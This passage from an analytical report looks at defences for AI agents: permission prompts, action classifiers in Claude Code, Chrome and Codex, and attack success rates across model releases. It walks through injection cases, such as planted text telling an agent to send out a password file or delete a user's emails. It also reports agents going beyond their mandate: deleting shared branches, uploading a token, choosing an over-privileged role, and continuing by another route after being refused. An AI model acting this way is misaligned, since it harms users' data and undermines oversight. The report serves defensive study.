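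Some of these confirmations would hold up better than others against a hijacked model. Chrome identifies sensitive sites from a fixed list, so injected text cannot suppress the prompt, but a site missing from the list gets no protection. The confirmation before purchases and messages has to work on any website, so some part of the system must detect that the step is consequential. Parker compares this check to Google's other safety classifiers and says the company is still working on edge cases.

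An attacker can exploit borderline cases when the model decides whether to ask for approval. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that an agent is likely to ask before an obviously critical action such as opening the camera, even under injection, but may treat a redirect to another website as a helpful part of the task and not ask. Where the team can define the action in advance, it is safer for ordinary software to trigger the prompt, for example whenever the agent tries to email someone the user has never written to.

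Having the user complete the last step is a stronger form of confirmation. In Google's example, the agent puts T-shirts in a basket and hands control to the shopper at the payment page, where the shopper can see the price and the shop. This takes little effort for an occasional purchase, but it rules out unattended work. A company that processes hundreds of invoices would gain little from an agent that leaves every payment to its staff.

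Google has published no figures on how often users refuse these confirmations or whether they have ever stopped an attack. Related research on browser agents is mixed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and sometimes missed what it was doing. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied confirmations placed partway through a task. Salerno and colleagues report that their 48 participants preferred these to a single check at the end. A check partway through can also stop an agent before it sends anything, but the participants' preference does not show that people would catch an injected action.

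#### What a team could test

The missing experiment would put a realistic injection into an agent that people use for their own work, show them only occasional confirmations, and count how many they refuse. A company could run a harmless version on its own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them, and flagging low-quality approvals. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a one-off test of this kind. A team could repeat such a test every few weeks to check whether its prompts still work. This would cause some annoyance, and there is no evidence yet that it would keep people alert.

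Such tests should include attempts to deceive the reviewer. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that tire people with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. If the agent writes its own approval prompt, a hijacked agent can describe the stolen emails as "a reply to the supplier". The harness should instead show the recipient and the attached messages directly from the tool call.

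For approval prompts to work, a refusal must also prevent the agent from causing the same harm another way. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by a different method. This is useful when the agent finds a safe alternative, but a hijacked agent that cannot send an email may try to leak the same data by putting it into a web address. Users who reject a suspicious action therefore need a way to stop the whole task.

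## Can a second model decide which actions to allow?

Since people approve nearly every permission prompt, vendors have started using software to decide which actions to allow. Fixed rules can't do this alone, because whether a command is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for; deleting a folder, for example, is fine if the user wanted it gone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each added a second model that checks the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic has published the most about its version, the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which it tuned mainly to stop damage that involves no attacker.

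### Damage without an attacker

An agent can do harm while trying to help. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) calls an agent overeager when its actions materially exceed the user's "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. The researchers score how far the agent overstepped separately from the consequences, since an agent can go well beyond a request without any significant effect.

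Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. When a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it.

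Other companies' agents behave similarly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands with the same cleanup request, and three of the four deleted an old settings file of a type that often holds passwords. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 test runs, cites real incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gives the only broad count. The company reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses between September 2023 and May 2026. Of these, 188 (55 percent) involved no outside attacker. The true share could be lower, because Cyera sells data security and a wiped database is much easier to notice than a stolen email. Still, a team would have reason to check its agent's actions even if prompt injection were not a risk.

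The same check can block harmful actions whether they come from a prompt injection or the agent's own misjudgment, because a command that uploads a password file does the same damage either way. Anthropic tuned its classifier on overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent first reads the test and searches the code. The harness runs both steps immediately because the tools they use are on a fixed list of read-only tools. It does the same for commands that match the user's own narrow rules, such as a rule that permits a particular test command.

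The agent then edits a source file. Except for changes to certain protected files, edits inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, which keeps routine coding fast. They are exempt because the developer can review and undo them with version control.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic supplies the classifier's basic instructions, and customers can adjust what it treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. In March 2026 it trusted only the current repository by default and had just over twenty blocking rules. These covered destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, running code from unknown sources and skipping review. The list is now much longer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it includes merging a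 code change that no person has approved and disabling a test that guards security.

The classifier has to judge a command by its effect, so a chain of commands counts as one action. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, if the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should block a mass deletion on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

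A user can clear most blocks by naming the specific action. They can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and removes the message that set it. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen, because ordinary software enforces deny rules in every mode.

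When the classifier blocks an action, the harness gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to just one retry, and an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions eventually needs a person's approval.

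The check is also harder when an agent delegates work to a subagent, because the main agent's instructions would look like a user's request to a classifier. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while it can still compare the task with what the user wanted. The classifier reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, in case something the subagent read hijacked it. If the classifier detects a hijacking, the main agent still gets the results, with a warning attached.

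### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the results of those calls. Hostile text normally arrives in the results, so removing them keeps it away from the classifier.

Anthropic's example involves a file named .env, where developers commonly keep a project's passwords and keys. The agent reads a document containing an instruction to post this file to an outside address "for validation", and then tries to do so. The classifier never receives the document, so the text can't directly influence its decision. It also doesn't need the document to reject the action, because nothing the user asked for involves sending secrets to an outside address. The same reasoning would apply to the inbox attack, where the user asked for a summary and the agent proposed forwarding confidential mail.

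The classifier sometimes lacks useful information. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against injection.

The harness also removes the agent's explanations, since the agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly approved something. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

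None of this protects the main agent, which has to read the results to do its work. A separate probe therefore scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If something looks like a hijacking attempt, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The content stays, so a false alarm does little harm, but the agent can ignore the warning. Anthropic's published error rates are for the classifier and don't show how much the probe helps.

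Letting the agent read files without a check is a weaker part of the design. An injected agent can open private files, so the design depends on stopping the data from leaving. Claude Code now asks the user the first time its file tools read something outside the working folders, and a single answer can apply permanently.

### Why Anthropic accepted more misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model processes the same material again with step-by-step reasoning and can allow the action. Anthropic measured the error rates in March 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

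| | Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real calls | Dangerous actions missed, 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed, 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the filter has stopped, so it cannot catch anything the filter missed. It greatly reduces false alarms, but it adds a miss whenever it wrongly releases a harmful action.

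Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the filter alone would block about 850, and the two stages together about 40. If the agent also attempted ten dangerous actions, the filter would miss 0.7 of them on average and the full system 1.7, based on the miss rates for real overeager actions. Adding the second stage would therefore let through one extra dangerous action but avoid about 810 mistaken blocks. Nobody has published how common dangerous actions are, and the tradeoff looks much worse if they are frequent or if one of them could destroy a business.

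An agent that was mistakenly blocked every dozen calls would also infuriate users, who would go back to the mode that skips all checks. OpenAI made a similar choice with its automated code reviewer. It accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer problems, because people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy. Teams can only reduce the annoyance so far, though, because a check that never annoyed anyone would probably catch very little.

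The 17 percent miss rate is the more realistic of the full system's two miss rates, but also the less precise. It represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample includes only actions that an Anthropic employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The problem seems hard to solve with better wording because the user's request is ambiguous, and a careful colleague would ask what the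 user meant.

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Its study of 1,053 testers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

### What later evidence adds

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The improved classifier missed 7 percent of all the attacks, down from 12 percent.

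That total includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A separate set that Apollo withheld from Anthropic provides better evidence. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and newly missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. If the initial miss rate on this set was also 12 percent, it fell to about 8 percent, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo chose the attacks to expose weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate in normal use. However, the figure may understate the miss rate against a determined attacker, who would look for new attacks, because the retest seems to have reused attacks that predate the improvements.

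Serious unrequested harm was rarer in flagged auto-mode sessions than in flagged sessions with manual approval, which points the same way. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity. Users chose their own mode, which could distort the comparison, and so could the flagging. If Anthropic's safety systems tend to flag sessions in which the classifier blocks a dangerous action, auto mode would collect many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened. The harmful share of its flagged sessions would then fall even if the number of harmful sessions stayed the same. Counts of harmful sessions per thousand total sessions in each mode would avoid this problem, but Anthropic gives only the shares.

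Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Auto mode was not yet the default, so these users had opted in, and heavy users of Claude Code were already more inclined to let it run unattended. Those who opted in might have produced more pull requests in any mode. The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of useful work, particularly if colleagues have to review them all. Fewer interruptions plausibly raise output, but a company would have to assign the modes at random to find out by how much.

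Customers' accounts show more about how people work with the classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, profiles three customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had been building a similar system, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out. He has since left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it had three pull requests ready in the morning.

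At Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. It might be, but mistaken blocks alone could produce that number. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistaken block. Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were mistakes.

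Anthropic's individual examples of actions blocked in its own offices are more persuasive. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down about two thousand running jobs, which would have destroyed AI training work on hundreds of processors. In a third, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full control of the account. None of these cases involved an attacker.

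### Chrome's critic and Codex's reviewer

Google separates the checking model from untrusted content even more strictly. In Chrome, a planning model reads web pages and proposes each step, such as clicking a button. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the step serves the user's goal. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot feed it text directly. If the critic vetoes a step, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

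The critic has less context than Anthropic's classifier, but Parker argues that approving or rejecting one step is a simpler job. The critic suits clear mismatches, such as an agent trying to send a message when the user is shopping for T-shirts. It seems less suited to choosing between two plausible hotels, because the relevant facts are on the page. Chrome also scans each page for injections while the planning model works. Its scanner prevents the agent from acting on content classified as an attack, whereas Claude Code's probe adds a warning. Blocking gives stronger protection, but false positives are more disruptive. Google has published no error rates for the critic or the scanner.

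OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox that by default lets the agent read files, edit within set folders and run local commands, with no network access. A second model reviews only the agent's requests to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own staff. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and manual approval would have interrupted people for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven, after which the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask in three.

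Codex's reviewer also receives more than Anthropic's classifier does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the agent's visible messages and the tool outputs among the reviewer's inputs, and the reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks. It could therefore find out where the name of job "abc123" came from. But an attacker's text can also reach the model that is supposed to stop the attack. No published experiment compares the two designs on the same actions, so it is unclear which is better overall.

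In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of synthetic injection cases in which the attacker tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the refusal rate for injection cases dropped to 90.2 percent, although they thought most of the additional misses were not very serious. These results look better than Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate, but Anthropic took its 52 actions from real sessions, and synthetic cases may be easier to recognise.

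The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI compared its decisions with ones that users had approved, and people approve things readily, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled. They also warn that the reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent could still ruin files in a folder it may edit. OpenAI advises teams with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs, instead of making the reviewer more lenient. This is good advice for any of these products because it leaves the model fewer decisions to get wrong.

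### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. At the time, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. The mode reached individual Pro subscribers in May and became an option for customers on other companies' cloud platforms in early June. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July and made it the default on individual and Team plans on 14 August, less than five months after the preview.

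Enterprise customers had a few more weeks before Claude Code version 2.1.283 made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's release notes show that later versions were out by 6 October, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed the wider default in November. Most of Anthropic's other apps switched in late October, and Enterprise customers again switched later.

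Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including scripted runs and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Nobody is there to answer a prompt during a scripted run, so Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has provided for it.

### One fallible model guarding another

When the design came out in March, Willison wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic. The same model can block an action once and allow it another time, and testing can't prove that it will block the next one. In August, after reading Anthropic's results, he accepted that auto mode was better than constant permission prompts, but said he wanted to concentrate on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

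Anthropic replies that an attack has to get past two layers. It must get the agent to propose a harmful action, and then the classifier, which has not read the attacker's text, must judge that action safe and in line with the user's request. If the agent obeyed one injection in 100 and the classifier missed 5.7 percent of the resulting theft attempts, about one attack in 1,750 would succeed.

This calculation assumes the two failures are independent, which is doubtful. An injection that leads to an ordinary-looking action is more likely to get past both models than a crude one. Two models from the same company may also make the same mistakes, since they had similar training. Withholding the tool results weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it, because the classifier still judges a command that the hijacked agent wrote. The real rate is therefore probably higher than one in 1,750, though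 still well below the agent's own failure rate. The objection is weaker for accidental damage, because nobody is searching for the classifier's mistakes.

Some of Anthropic's stricter settings have the same weakness. It has added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should block even when the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside. This prevents a user from overriding the block, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category. A deny rule or a closed network connection doesn't depend on that judgement. Nuro combines both kinds of control. Its engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and use the classifier for the rest.

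Anthropic said in March that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it has kept to that advice since. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and verifies each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

Zhou and Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, make a further exception for communication. Zhou checks each code review that Claude writes for him before it goes out to colleagues, and Magnussen has configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Both have kept human approval for actions that are hard to undo and rare enough that a person has some chance of reading what they approve. An approval step would also have stopped the inbox attack before anything was sent, provided the person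 looked at the address.

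## How resistant are current models, and when do vendors judge that enough?

An action classifier helps only after an attack has misled the agent. How often that happens depends mainly on the agent's model, and models have become much harder to mislead since 2025. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, offers the best record of a vendor deciding how much resistance is enough, because Anthropic published attack success rates each time it widened access.

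### Claude in Chrome, from pilot to general release

Anthropic announced the Claude for Chrome extension in August 2025 as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* described a test with 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted the user's emails after reading a message, apparently from the user's employer, that asked for a mailbox clean-up and stated that no further confirmation was needed. After Anthropic added safeguards, including new model instructions and a block on certain types of website, the rate fell to 11.2 percent.

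Anthropic did not think this was good enough for a general release. It wanted to learn about more kinds of attack and get the rates "much closer to zero", but didn't name a target. It went ahead with the pilot partly because internal tests could not reproduce how people really browse, and it asked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. It also said 11.2 percent was lower than the rate for its existing computer-use feature. Both rates came from an experimental autonomous mode. By default, the extension asked before high-risk actions such as buying something or sharing personal data.

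Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, praised Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks, but called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine that releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. By then it was testing with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the pilot's safeguards, and 1.4 percent with the latest ones.

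In August 2026, Anthropic made the extension generally available on every paid plan and let Claude act without approval for each step. By then, none of the attacks in the original test worked on its three latest models, even without safeguards, so Anthropic retired that test. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Without safeguards, 3.8 percent of these attacks succeeded against Opus 5. With safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

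| Date | Who got access | Test | Without safeguards | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% (Opus 4.5) | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | Attacks from professional red-teamers | 3.8% (Opus 5) | 0% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) |

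### Why the figures do not form one curve

The rates in the table come from different tests, so the apparent steady fall from 23.6 percent to almost nothing is not a like-for-like comparison. Opus 4.5 was run on two of the tests. With the best safeguards of November 2025, its rate was 1.4 percent on the test Anthropic used then and 16.7 percent on the harder one. Anthropic also changed some settings, such as whether the model reasons at length before acting, but the stronger attacks are probably the main reason for the difference.

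The same comparison makes the November safeguards look much weaker. They had cut Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0 to 1.4 percent on the earlier test, but only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent on the harder one. So the protection that had supported the wider beta did very little against better attacks, and the November results did not reveal this.

Adding other published results would make the curve zigzag. A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. VentureBeat reported from the card for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, that 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded in a browser test without safeguards. That rate is far above either figure for the older Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.8 was not necessarily less resistant. The rate in that test had been falling with each generation, from 50.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and safeguards reduced Opus 4.8's rate to 0.5 percent.

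Even the meaning of "attack success rate" varies. Some rates are the share of attempts that succeeded, while others are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which gives a higher number. Anthropic counts only the attacks that a model encounters, and in the August test Opus 4.5 encountered fewer because of how it carried out its tasks. Anthropic also replaced its grader with one less likely to record a success by mistake.

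Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. On the harder test, the rate without safeguards fell from 17.6 percent for Opus 4.5 to 3.8 percent for Opus 5, which is good evidence that the models themselves improved.

### Trajectory Labs' comparison of Claude Code and Codex

In Trajectory Labs' July 2026 evaluation, which also covered OpenAI's agent, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation but had not seen the 72 scenarios, each of which the testers ran ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

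| Agent and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

These results are better evidence about the models than about auto mode, which Anthropic used them to support. Claude resisted nearly every attack without any permission checks, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Codex's reviewer had more to stop, and attacks succeeded less than a third as often with it as without it. OpenAI's model was less resistant when it operated a browser from screenshots than when its tools returned text.

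The testers had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, an earlier Claude model, so no model in the comparison faced attacks tailored to it. It is hard to know which company this favoured. Attacks that work on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a competitor's model. But Anthropic trains new models on attacks that beat its current ones, so it may have trained its latest models on similar attacks.

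Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in either company's own extension, so the results don't give a rate for Claude in Chrome. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.

The effective sample is also smaller than 720, because ten runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 observations, and zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. The real upper limit lies somewhere between that and the 0.4 percent that 720 independent attempts would give.

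### How developers train models to resist

Developers mostly train resistance with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for good behaviour so that it becomes more likely to repeat it. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages, gives the model a task on those pages, and rewards it for recognising the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even when they sound official or urgent. If a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds the attack to a library that it uses to train later models and improve the safeguards. The library draws on automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use.

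OpenAI has automated much of the search for attacks. It used reinforcement learning to train the Atlas attacker, which wrote the resignation email, to plan attacks that unfold over many steps. *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2025) reports that when the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it (adversarial training) and uses records of the attack to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. This lets OpenAI fix weaknesses before criminals find them, but only if its own attacker finds them first.

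In July 2026 OpenAI described a stronger system called GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trains the attacker at the same time as a varied group of defender models. The attacker earns rewards for causing genuine failures, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earn them for resisting the attack while still finishing the original task. Without that second condition, a defender could earn rewards by refusing to handle email at all. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

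OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its automated attacker found a successful attack on GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. In November 2025, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. The companies were describing different attackers and targets, so they could both have been right at the time. But if automated attackers are now better than people, a test that relies only on human attackers may miss many attacks that would work.

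Test results can overstate a model's resistance to prompt injection if the developer uses the same attacker for adversarial training and testing. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and also tested the model with GPT-Red's attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of the indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain may reflect the model's familiarity with GPT-Red's methods.

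OpenAI's models did worse when tested with attacks from outside the company. The security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in hijacking AI agents, tested them with 1,810 attacks from the 2026 rounds. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Even 8.5 percent is a lot for an agent with access to someone's bank account. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

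### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can study a defence and revise the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, applied this approach to a range of published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). Many of the defences had performed very well in their original tests, but most failed badly against adaptive attacks designed for each one.

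Most of the defences in that study protected older models, so its failure rates don't apply to current products. But its point about testing has held up. Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards, for example, collapsed under stronger attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI now test with automated attackers or repeated attempts, and newer models do better on these tests too. Digital Applied (2026) cites the Fable 5 system card's results for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41 percent for Fable 5 and 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8.

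Coding results are a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks elsewhere, and a team that relies on them when building a browser agent could badly underestimate the risk. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 tests that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

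Unusual situations can reveal weaknesses too. OpenAI gave its models a simulated browsing task in which they could find a message board with posts encouraging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52 percent of samples, although only 3.77 percent of indirect attacks had worked on it in OpenAI's main test. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board task to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 percent figure is not an estimate for normal use. GPT-6 Astra sometimes interacted with the board but never followed the instructions.

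Teams also have to repeat their tests when they change models. In October 2026, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol, which implies a failure rate of 2.87 percent, almost 14 times that of GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same family. Newer versions are not always more robust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that OpenAI had adjusted both November models after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are a separate problem from indirect injection, but an update could weaken resistance to either.

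Mowshowitz also pointed to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. He expects this to make evaluations increasingly misleading. With prompt injection, a model might treat planted text more cautiously when it recognises a test than when it is sorting someone's real mail. Teams could reduce this by planting harmless injections in realistic work, although the model might recognise some of those as tests too.

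### What happens when attackers keep trying

If attempts were independent, at Fable 5's 0.3 percent rate the chance of at least one success would pass 50 percent at 231 attempts and reach about 95 percent at 1,000. Anthropic has also given a rate of less than 0.08 percent for an extension configuration using Opus 4.8, on an internal test of known techniques. At exactly 0.08 percent, 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 55 percent chance of producing at least one success.

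Real attempts are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 results show. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight attempts and practically 100 percent long before the 200th. It actually took 200 attempts to reach 78.6 percent. The likely reason is that scenarios differ a lot. In some, an attack succeeds almost immediately, while in others everything the attacker tries fails. Resending a failed email a thousand times may achieve nothing, so assuming independence can greatly overstate the danger of repetition.

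But attackers can change the wording after each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. They can also practise in private. Adnan Khan tested his attack on Cline's issue sorter in a copy of the repository. A criminal with a subscription to an email assistant could try thousands of messages on their own account, then send the intended victim only the one that worked.

An attack that works on one user may also work on many others who have the same agent, so a vendor with a very low average attack success rate could still face a large incident. A vendor that notices the first few cases can block the attack for everyone. The harm then depends on how quickly someone notices, which attack success rates don't measure.

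### Are low rates enough, or does security need guarantees?

The case for more autonomy is that no security measure is perfect, and low attack rates make serious harm unlikely in ordinary use. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one in every 124,000 web pages. An agent that read 1,000 average pages a day would encounter one about every four months. If 0.3 percent of those encounters led to a successful attack, one would succeed about every 113 years. Most of the planted text in the study was not designed to steal anything.

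That estimate applies only to a user whom nobody is targeting. For a vendor with a million such users, about 24 attacks would succeed each day. The estimate also assumes that web pages stay as they are, but more effective agents with access to money would give criminals more reason to plant attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the published percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

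Those who want guarantees are thinking of a different user, one who has something worth stealing and faces a determined attacker. An average over a fixed set of attacks is little help in predicting whether that attacker can find one that works. They prefer deterministic controls, which would block new attacks as well as known ones, and Willison still takes this view after the much better results of 2026.

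Both positions seem right for different products. A low attack success rate is probably enough for an agent that compares hotels in a browser without the user's logins, because a successful attack would achieve little. But if an agent can pay suppliers or read every customer record, one successful attack might cost more than the agent saves in a year. In that case, even a 0.3 percent rate is too high unless something else limits the loss.

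Anthropic tells users in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that the risk "is not zero". It strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or open work accounts with sensitive company data. But it has also made automatic approval the default in the extension's main side panel.

Anthropic's launch announcement promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, many of which contain sensitive company data, so a business that followed the safety guide's advice would have to give up some of the advertised uses. Under the guide, users are also responsible for everything Claude does in their browser, including purchases and messages. Anthropic has judged the remaining risk low enough to release the product, but a customer has to judge separately whether it is low enough to connect the product to a sensitive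 system, and would bear much of the harm if that judgement were wrong.

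## What is gained and lost by limiting where an agent can send data?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow injected instructions, so many teams also restrict how an agent can send data out. An agent with no way to transmit data cannot leak it, even if an injection succeeds.

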